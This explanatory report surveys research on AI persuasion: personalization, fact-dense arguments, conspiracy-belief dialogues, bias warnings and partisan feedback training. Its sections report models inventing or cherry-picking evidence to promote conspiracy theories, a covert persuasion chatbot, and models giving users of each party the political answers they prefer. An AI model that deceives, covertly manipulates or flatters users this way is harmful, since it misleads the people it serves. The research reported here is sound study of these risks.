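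The researchers personalized the conversations in several ways. In one experiment, they gave the model each person's initial rating and the reason they gave for it. In others, they trained models on conversations that included nine further facts, such as age, party and ideology, or used a second model with access to the same facts to pick the most persuasive reply. Personal data added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation on average, and no method added more than 1 point. A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so the data contributed about a twentieth of the total.

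| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the user | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models only) | 2.32 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

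The last row shows the effect of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o to post-training alone. Their own persuasion training, which used a second model to pick replies, added an average of 0.63 points for commercial models, much less than for open ones.

The changes that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it state more checkable claims. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion among all the versions tested.

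The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately, so something else about the fact-filled conversations might have persuaded people. But PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes a study of voters, led by Lin, in which chatbots were less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. That makes it more likely that the facts themselves matter.

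### Persuasion and accuracy

When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to use facts. With the same change in instructions, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

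The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may make false claims because it runs out of true ones that support its argument.

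Newer models show much the same pattern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against people with a record of persuading others. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points, beating elite debaters by 4.6 points even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

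Listeners were poor at spotting the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The researchers did not design these experiments to test tailoring, but some of the evidence bears on it. Most human persuaders said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions rather than facts, and their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison is only correlational, but it gives no sign that fitting an argument to someone's values works better.

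### Appeals to party, religion and nationality

An appeal to group identity can work differently from an argument fitted to someone's age or personality, because it can invoke loyalty and shared experience and can depend on who seems to be speaking. An AI might choose arguments that suit a group without naming it, or speak as a member of the group. It might also appeal to an identity that includes other groups, as a chatbot did in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) by presenting White Americans and Latin American immigrants as one group with a shared future.

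Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 facts about each reader, including party, religion and ethnicity. None of these three produced more persuasive arguments than any other fact, such as age or education. But they told GPT-4 not to mention what it knew about the reader, so the experiment did not test open appeals such as "As Christians, we...".

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested messages tailored to readers' politics, religiosity, age and sex. Participants read six short social media posts for cancer charities and divided a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three included one post that matched the participant's profile, one written for a contrasting profile and one generic post.

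In the first experiment, with 658 people, matched posts raised no more than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less than either. In the second, with 642 people, matched posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. These averages combine posts by GPT-4.5 and by people. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI posts in both experiments but recruited new people to write the human posts for the second, and these writers wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves. The new writers could explain part of the gain, although there was no clear difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped.

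Participants' ratings suggest that matching a post to the reader's identity helped little, but mismatching it made the post less persuasive. In the second experiment, they rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's matched posts at 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts at 4.94 and its mismatched posts at 4.55. A post that mentions prayer, for example, may put off someone who isn't religious. The profile used for mismatched posts reversed every trait at once, so the experiment cannot show whether politics, religion, age or sex mattered most.

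Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write speeches for climate action that appealed to values such as fairness, which liberals tend to emphasize, or loyalty, which conservatives tend to emphasize. People found speeches that suited their ideology more persuasive. In one study, they were also willing to donate more to politicians who used such speeches, but this effect was not significant in a preregistered study where each person read only one speech. Neither study compared these speeches with a generic one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, models told to appeal to the audience's moral values were less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

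The speaker's identity may matter more than how well the argument fits the audience. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a GPT-4.1 chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and the researchers separately varied which side of an issue it took. Conversations that challenged people's expectations of a party reduced polarization. For example, a Republican might think better of Democrats after meeting one who shares their view on an issue. That finding is about how people see a group, and doesn't show that a message from one's own side is better at changing minds about policy.

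*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) varied where people thought an AI came from. The researchers had expected people to resist a foreign AI, especially on political subjects, but its perceived origin made no difference to how persuasive it was. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, however, reading that ChatGPT was biased against one's party reduced its success in correcting misconceptions by 28%. Most of ChatGPT's corrective effect remained, so people can learn from an AI that they associate with the other side.

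### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers still interpret this evidence differently. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* contrasts early doubts about AI microtargeting with stronger recent findings, while *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization. Much of the conflict arises because studies compare tailored messages with different alternatives. Tailored messages often persuade better than mismatched ones, and tailored AI can persuade better than an ordinary person, but it usually has little or no advantage over the same AI without personal data.

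Salvi and colleagues' debates are the main exception among the political experiments, possibly because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. With so little space, the choice of argument matters a lot, and knowing that someone is a retired teacher could help in choosing it. A chatbot that makes 37 claims is likely to include one that appeals to a retired teacher even without any information about the person. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for why the number of claims predicts persuasion. But the charity posts were even shorter, and tailoring helped them in only one of two experiments, so length can't be the whole explanation.

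Participants in the debates also revealed little about their own views, because each had to argue for an assigned side. In an ordinary conversation, people tell the chatbot what they think and why. It can adapt its argument to what they say, so a profile would add less. This might explain why personal data had a small effect in the 2025 experiments, where every version of the AI could reply to what people wrote.

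The quality of the data matters too. Age, sex and party are poor guides to what a particular person thinks about NATO, and the person's own reasons for a view are likely to be more useful. Personality may be more informative for some purposes, but Matz and colleagues measured it with a 30-item questionnaire, while a campaign would usually have to guess it from online behaviour. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalization works best, and by how much, instead of whether it works.

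The topic may also limit how much tailoring helps. An ad for a trip to Rome can stress food, history or nightlife, depending on the reader, but sneakers offer fewer features to stress. In the debates, GPT-4's advantage over humans when it had personal data was no longer statistically significant on topics where people held strong opinions. That result is inconclusive, because the estimate was still a 64.2% increase in odds over a human, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%.

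Chance is a simpler explanation. Small experiments produce estimates that vary widely, and the ones that reach statistical significance tend to overstate the true effect. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 involved 300 people, while the 2025 experiments involved tens of thousands. The best current estimate is therefore that a profile adds about half a point on a 100-point scale in a conversation about policy. This is an average shift in agreement, so it does not mean that one person in 200 changes sides. The estimate comes from models released by early 2025, and current ones may use personal data better.

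People in all these experiments were also already paying attention, whereas a campaign would have to get their attention first. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot in daily life. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that quietly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views shifted by 0.034 SD. A single open conversation on the subject shifted other participants' views about ten times as much, by 0.36 SD. The covert chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment, so part of the gap may reflect how seldom it got to make its case, and knowing a user's age or party would not have given it more chances.

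## Conversations that answer a person's own reasons

Tailoring arguments to a person's recorded traits adds little to an AI's persuasiveness, but a chatbot can also respond to the evidence the person gives for a belief. Such conversations have moved beliefs by 12 points or more on a 100-point scale, although much of that change may come from the facts in the replies rather than from the tailoring.

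### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed that earlier corrections had failed because a standard rebuttal can miss the points that convinced a particular believer. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may rely on different evidence. Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by emotional needs instead, such as a wish for control or certainty. If that explanation is right, evidence should do little to change these beliefs.

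The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The AI then received the person's explanation and rating, and tried to persuade them that the theory was false. For example, someone might argue that the US government must have destroyed the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. The AI could reply that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants rated their belief again. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated subject.

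Belief fell more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In both experiments, they lost about a fifth of their original belief. In the first, 27.4% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The conversations also reduced belief in politically charged theories, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election, where the effect was 10.6 points. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their beliefs, the effect was 5.8 points.

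The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and the rest misleading.

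In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September cover 2,094 people instead of 2,190. The reduction in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months, but the more detailed figures here come from the original analysis and may have changed slightly. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two new experiments. These experiments are better evidence than the reanalysis because they don't depend on the faulty dataset.

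### Which part of the conversation does the work

The 2024 study shows that the conversations reduced people's belief in their theories, but it doesn't show that answering each person's own reasons caused the reduction. The control group heard nothing about its theories, so a detailed rebuttal written for everyone might have reduced belief just as much.

In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, changing one feature or another each time. Most of the changes did not eliminate the effect. The researchers have since cited this experiment to argue that AI persuades mainly by supplying a large amount of relevant evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same for political issues.

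People do not seem to need to believe that the evidence comes from a machine to be persuaded by it. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought the AI was human. This suggests that the effect does not depend on people thinking an AI has no stake in the argument, or finding it less embarrassing to lose an argument to one.

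*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of tailoring an AI's replies to 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In both versions, the AI checked the specific claim the person had made. One version tailored the information to the person, and the other appealed to their values. Both reduced people's confidence in the claim, with no significant difference between them, so appealing to values added nothing measurable once the AI had addressed the claim.

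Both versions also did better than simply telling people the claim was wrong. That comparison still doesn't isolate tailoring, because a bare denial contains much less evidence than a conversation. Argyle and colleagues' experiments on controversial political issues give some reason to doubt that tailoring helps, since interacting with the AI was not clearly more persuasive than seeing a generic message. However, attitudes to a policy may depend less on a single piece of evidence than belief in a conspiracy theory does, in which case there would be less for a personal reply to refute.

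A cleaner test would show some believers a reply to their own reasons and others a reply written for someone who holds the same theory for different reasons. Both sets of replies would be about the same length and contain about the same number of facts.

The method has worked on quite different theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, used it in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when many facts were still emerging. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, used it on much older beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice.

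### Using the same method to spread conspiracy theories

An AI that can answer someone's doubts about the official story can also answer their doubts about a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a theory they were unsure about, rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100, and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. In the third experiment, they told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the other three, they allowed it to invent evidence. An AI fact-checker found that 91% of the chosen theories were false.

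| Model | Change in belief, AI argued for the theory | Change in belief, AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
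| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the accuracy instruction, these models raised belief about as well as they lowered it. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, because it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Arguing against the theory was more effective only in producing the largest changes in belief. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

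Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory but hardly affected how well it refuted one. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

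Even when the AI did argue for the theory, the accuracy instruction reduced its effect to 64% of the usual level. The AI could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. For example, it could make a secret government spraying programme sound likely without saying anything false, by describing real cases in which governments experimented on their citizens.

GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, mostly would not promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to support them, and belief in them fell by 14 points on average. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists being used this way, but the Anthropic, Google and xAI models tested in early 2026 did not.

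Correcting the false claims afterward worked well. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied to them. A second AI then read the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But these people got the correction within minutes, from an AI that had access to everything they had been told. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get neither advantage.

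People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to post it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Nobody published anything, so the result depends on people predicting their own behaviour correctly.

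In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI that supported their theory above the AI that argued against it for collaboration, strength of argument and new information. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the supportive AI was confirming something they already suspected. But when Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the AI that argued against the theory got the higher ratings. The researchers do not explain the conflict, so neither result is good evidence of whether people prefer AI that agrees with them.

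### Conversations about candidates

Lin and colleagues tried a looser version of the method on voters. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported one of them. The researchers told the AI to be respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

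The AI mostly changed the views of people who opposed its candidate. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that people who already supported the AI's candidate became only slightly more supportive.

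The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 national elections. Opponents of the AI's candidate moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents switched their vote when asked how they would vote that day. Some may already have been wavering and would have changed their answer anyway. Americans may have moved less because they had heard so much about Trump and Harris that few arguments were new to them. The shift was more than 10 points in a Massachusetts experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs, where many voters probably had weaker opinions.

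*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect on voters remained a month later, so a 3.9-point shift would shrink to about 1.3 points. The effects of the conspiracy conversations faded much less, perhaps because believers who learn that a piece of evidence is false seldom hear a new defence of it. Voters during a campaign hear new arguments for both candidates every day.

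Lin and colleagues also classified the AI's messages by 27 persuasive strategies. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion. The AI used emotional appeals, explicit calls to vote and attempts to answer objections in advance less often, and these were less persuasive. Conversations about a candidate's policies also moved people more than conversations about personality.

Most of the AI's claims were accurate, but those for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than those for left-leaning ones. This held in every country and for every model, even though the researchers had told the AI to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suspect the cause is an imbalance in what the models have learned. If so, voters who asked an AI to argue for a right-leaning candidate would tend to get less accurate answers than those who asked it to argue for a left-leaning one,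 even if nobody intended to mislead them.

### Warning people that the AI is biased

The participants in these experiments had little reason to think that the AI was on the other side politically. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people do have reason to think so, in their experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT discussed one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. The researchers told ChatGPT to be as persuasive as possible without making anything up.

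Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a waiting page with no information
- a general note that AI can be biased, although companies try to prevent it
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party
- a heavier version of that warning, with details of political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a leading politician from the other party

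People who saw the waiting page lowered their agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The heavier warning reduced that change by 28%, to 0.86 points, and the lighter one reduced it by 23%, to 0.93. The general note that AI can be biased made no measurable difference, so people seem to have reacted to the suggestion that ChatGPT was against their party. The warnings had about the same effect on Democrats and Republicans.

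The warnings also made people less likely to change their minds completely. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% abandoned it after the waiting page and 22.1% after the heavier warning.

Participants who saw the heavier warning wrote more and pushed back more against ChatGPT's points. To measure pushback, DiGiuseppe and Robison had an AI model read the conversations two at a time and decide which participant was more argumentative. They combined about 60 of these comparisons per conversation into a score, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. There was little sign that these participants gave up on the conversation or dismissed what ChatGPT said without considering it, although the researchers could measure dismissiveness less reliably.

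This may explain why most of the effect survived. People who argue with a biased source instead of ignoring it have to read its replies, and each objection gives the AI another of their reasons to address. The warning also gave people grounds to distrust ChatGPT without telling them what was wrong with any particular argument. Arguing is only a plausible explanation, because the researchers did not vary how much people argued.

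The warnings were also fairly mild. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT "might inadvertently" reflect the other side's views, whereas a politician would probably accuse it of lying. They point to an earlier experiment on the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, in which information moved opinion by 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions but by only 3 when researchers had stirred up people's party loyalties and presented the information rudely.

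The 28% may also be too low, because every participant had a conversation and some would probably have agreed less with the misconception the second time even without one. If 0.20 points of the change would have happened anyway, the effect of persuasion would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or 34%. In the 2024 conspiracy study, belief fell by only 1–3% among people who discussed something else, so the correction is probably small.

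### Who would start such a conversation?

In all these experiments, the researchers decided whom the AI would argue with and what it would argue, so the results don't show that people would seek out an AI that disputes their views. Vargiu and Nai make a similar point about elections, where people can ignore a persuasive chatbot or listen to its rivals. When He and colleagues let people choose a fact-checker, most liberals and conservatives picked the one that used their own side's outlets.

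A reputation for bias could affect whether people choose to have these conversations more than whether the conversations persuade them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the heavier warning reduced people's willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again by 0.20 SD, measured after they had already had a conversation with it. Someone who hears the same warning before ever trying ChatGPT might never start a conversation, and an experiment that assigns everyone one cannot measure how often that happens.

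Suppose a conversation lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 points, but only one believer in ten would agree to have it outside an experiment. If those volunteers responded like everyone else, average belief among all believers would fall by 1.2 points. To test whether volunteers respond differently, researchers could ask believers whether they want their theory challenged, then assign the conversations at random regardless of the answer. The effect on those who said no would show how much of the 12-point drop comes from people who would not have chosen the conversation.

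People can also come across such an AI without looking for one. Someone who asks a general chatbot about the moon landings may want only information and get a correction too. Most of the systems in the September 2026 audit gave the accepted answer on climate change whatever the user believed. But those systems were answering questions, not following instructions to keep arguing until the user changed their mind.

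## Could users' choices drive AI models apart politically?

People who would never start a conversation with an AI that disputes their views may pick one that shares them. Their choice could change the system, because developers train models on users' reactions. OpenAI did this with thumbs-up clicks before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If most of a model's users supported one party, their feedback might move its answers towards that party.

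Törnberg and colleagues expect a process they call the "centrifugal alignment spiral". Suppose one AI system seems slightly more conservative than its rivals and so attracts somewhat more Republicans. Its developer trains the next version on their feedback, so Republicans like its answers better. More Republicans then choose it and more Democrats leave, while a rival with mostly Democratic users moves the other way. The systems end up far apart politically, although no company planned it.

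The spiral depends on three conditions: politics has to affect which system people choose, feedback from different audiences has to change the models' general behaviour, and people have to notice those changes and choose accordingly. The experiment by Heseltine and colleagues supports the first, though reputation may explain part of what they found. Törnberg and colleagues tested the second on real models and simulated what would happen if all three held.

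### Training copies of a model on partisan feedback

The researchers made two copies of the same open model. They trained one on feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from the reverse mix. The feedback covered 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of the American public. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and 50 simulated users each marked the best and the worst. Each simulated user always preferred whichever of the available answers was most popular among real members of their party.

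Both copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, with no information about who was asking. The researchers repeated the whole procedure five times for each model.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns) | New questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 1.5 | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20 | 20.6% |
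| Mistral | 7 | 12.1% |

In all five runs of every model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing this in all five runs. The direction is better evidence than the percentages, because two copies trained on identical feedback would also sometimes disagree by chance, and the main experiment didn't include such pairs to measure how often.

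The size of the split depended heavily on how hard the researchers trained the models. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen disagreed on only 3.1% of the questions and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%.

The simulated audiences were also far more partisan than real ones. The largest gap Heseltine and colleagues found would give each system in a two-system market an audience split of about 60/40. The simulated Democrats all ranked the answers the same way, whereas real Democrats disagree with one another. Törnberg and colleagues present the 90/10 split as a stress test, not as an estimate of what is happening now. The models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, but it is unclear which way that biases the result, since the copies of GPT-OSS diverged more than those of the smaller Mistral.

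For a harder test, the researchers removed a whole subject, such as economic policy, from the training questions and then asked the copies only about that subject. Qwen's copies still chose different answers from each other about as often as before, and they kept between two-thirds and a little over four-fifths of the partisan difference, depending on the prompt's wording. Qwen had apparently learned which positions tend to go together in American politics. The effect was weaker in the other models. Mistral's copies split reliably along party lines mainly on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's copies often disagreed without a consistent partisan direction. Feedback about abortion might therefore change a model's answers about taxes, but it won't do so in every model.

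### A simulation of choice and learning

The simulation places users and models on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In each round, every user chooses one of four models. The appeal of model m to user i is

Uᵢₘ = −α × |xᵢ − zₘ| + ρ × rᵢₘ

where

- xᵢ is the user's political position, which never changes
- zₘ is the model's current position
- α is how much users care about political distance
- rᵢₘ is 1 if the user chose this model in the last round and 0 otherwise
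- ρ is the extra appeal of a model the user has just used

The chance that the user picks a model is e^U for that model divided by the sum of e^U for all four. If α and ρ are both zero, users choose at random.

Each model then learns from the people who chose it:

new zₘ = zₘ + η × (fₘ − zₘ) − λ × zₘ

Here fₘ is the average position that the model's users express in their feedback, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls the model back towards the centre.

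One round is easy to work by hand. Most users in the simulation are near −0.4 or +0.4, so a 90/10 audience has an average position of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32 on its own side. Take two models that both start at zero, with a responsiveness (η) of 0.05:

model with the right-leaning audience: 0 + 0.05 × (0.32 − 0) = +0.016

model with the left-leaning audience: 0 + 0.05 × (−0.32 − 0) = −0.016

The pull towards the centre has no effect yet because both models start there. After one round they are 0.032 apart.

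If each model's audience stayed the same, the gap between the models would grow more slowly each round. With the simulation's usual pull towards the centre (λ = 0.01), it would level off at about 0.53 on a line 2 units long. With 60/40 audiences, it would level off at about 0.13. A spiral therefore requires the audiences to become more one-sided as the models move.

### When small differences grow

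In the main simulation, 5,000 users chose among four models for 100 rounds. The models began close to the centre, with small random differences, and ended much further apart. They kept nearly the same order from left to right, so a slight lean at the start largely determined where each finished. When Törnberg and colleagues shuffled the feedback, so that no model learned specifically from its own users, most of the separation disappeared.

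They set α at 4 in these runs, and the result depends on that choice. The two equations give an approximate threshold for models near the centre when users have no habit of returning to the same one (ρ = 0). Suppose a model is a small distance z to the right of its rivals' average. Its users' average position will then be about 0.41 × α × z, where 0.41 is how far the average user is from the centre. The model moves further right only if the pull of its audience beats the pull back to the centre:

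η × (0.41 × α × z − z) > λ × z

which simplifies to

α > (1 + λ/η) / 0.41

With the simulation's usual values, the models move apart only if α, which measures how much users care about political distance, exceeds about 2.9. Below that, the difference between the models shrinks. At an α of 2, for example, a model's users are on average closer to the centre than the model is, so learning from them makes it more moderate.

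The choice experiment cannot say directly how large α is. A given gap between the parties could come from people who care a lot about a small political difference, or from people who care a little about a large one. The researchers therefore used the formula

g = tanh(α × d)

where g is the gap between the parties' choices, written as a fraction, and tanh is a standard function that stays close to its input when the input is small. The symbol d is half the difference in political distance between the option a user finds more congenial and the other one. They tried two values of d:

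| Gap between Democrats' and Republicans' choices | α if d = 0.10 | α if d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points (first task) | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 19.9 points (later, paid task) | 2.02 | 4.03 |

Only the last of these values is above 2.9, and the main simulation uses it. That value combines the largest observed gap with the smallest assumed difference between the systems. People may well see a larger difference, given Grok's reputation. At a d of 0.40, the largest value the researchers considered, the 19.9-point gap would imply an α of only 0.5. So on political fit alone, most readings of the choice data suggest that the models would stay close together.

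Habit could make divergence more likely. Most participants in the choice experiment went back to a system they had already preferred, and adding that tendency to the simulation strengthened the divergence. Habit can also push a borderline case over the threshold for divergence. But people who return to a system because it writes good code will do so regardless of its politics.

There is no direct evidence for the third link in the spiral, that people would notice the differences partisan feedback produces and change systems because of them. Törnberg and colleagues propose a blind choice between partisan copies, which would test this. Their simulation can't show how soon a split might appear, because a round doesn't represent any particular length of time.

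### Pooling the feedback

Developers could break the spiral by training each model on feedback from people outside its own audience. To test this, the researchers took copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and replaced part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from simulated users who represented the whole population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies chose different answers |
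|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

They ran each condition only once, so some of the steps may be partly due to chance. A related test repeated the condition with no pooling and got 26.9% instead of 31.9%. The fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is much too large to be due to chance. The 3.8% is also a rough estimate of how often two copies of this model disagree when their audiences are the same, which suggests that partisan feedback caused most of the original split.

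The same caution applies to the related test of whether more feedback from the same audience drives copies further apart. Disagreement rose from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 32.9% with 50, but that increase is only about twice the difference between the two identical runs.

In the simulation, a stronger pull towards the centre also keeps the models from moving apart. Increasing λ from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the threshold for α from about 2.9 to about 4.9, which is above the highest value in the choice data.

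A developer whose chatbot has users from both parties pools their feedback automatically, unless it sorts them by politics. ChatGPT is in this position, and far more Americans have used it than have used Grok or Claude. Pooling is harder when one company's users are mostly Republicans and another's are mostly Democrats. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common tests and independent audits, but they recognize that companies want to protect their data and please their existing customers.

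As with other attempts at neutrality, someone has to decide whose views count and when to protect a minority's claims from the majority. A model trained on the average American's preferences could displease both sides equally, or it could favour the larger side.

### One model with two sets of answers

A company with a politically mixed audience could also keep its users by telling each one what they want to hear. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on balanced feedback in which every example named the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of new questions. Qwen did so for only 3–4%, and the results for GPT-OSS were less consistent.

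Mistral's separate copies had diverged least in the main experiment, and Qwen's had diverged most. Personalization might therefore replace a split between models with a split within a single model. The researchers trained each model only once for this test, so that pattern could easily be a coincidence.

The replacement is plausible because, in their choice equation, a model that adapts fully to each user has no political distance from anybody, so nobody has a political reason to leave it. Commercial systems already adapt somewhat. ChatGPT's memory moves its answers slightly towards the user's party, and Törnberg and Schimmel got much larger shifts by stating the user's politics outright. In the September 2026 audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, GPT-5.5's positions on abortion averaged 8.4 out of 10 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, with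 10 being the most permissive.

If one model gave different political answers to different users, the split would be harder to detect than one between Grok and Claude, because checking what ChatGPT tells other people requires access to their accounts or a convincing imitation of them. Both kinds of split could happen together if people chose a system that suited their views and it then tailored its answers to them.

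### Openly partisan chatbots

Companies can also build a partisan model on purpose for little money. *How Chatbots became Political* describes an early demonstration in which the researcher Rozado made LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT for about $2,000 in total by training a version of GPT-3.5 on partisan sources such as The New Yorker and National Review. The article predicted that companies would first make chatbots inoffensive and then give customers what they want.

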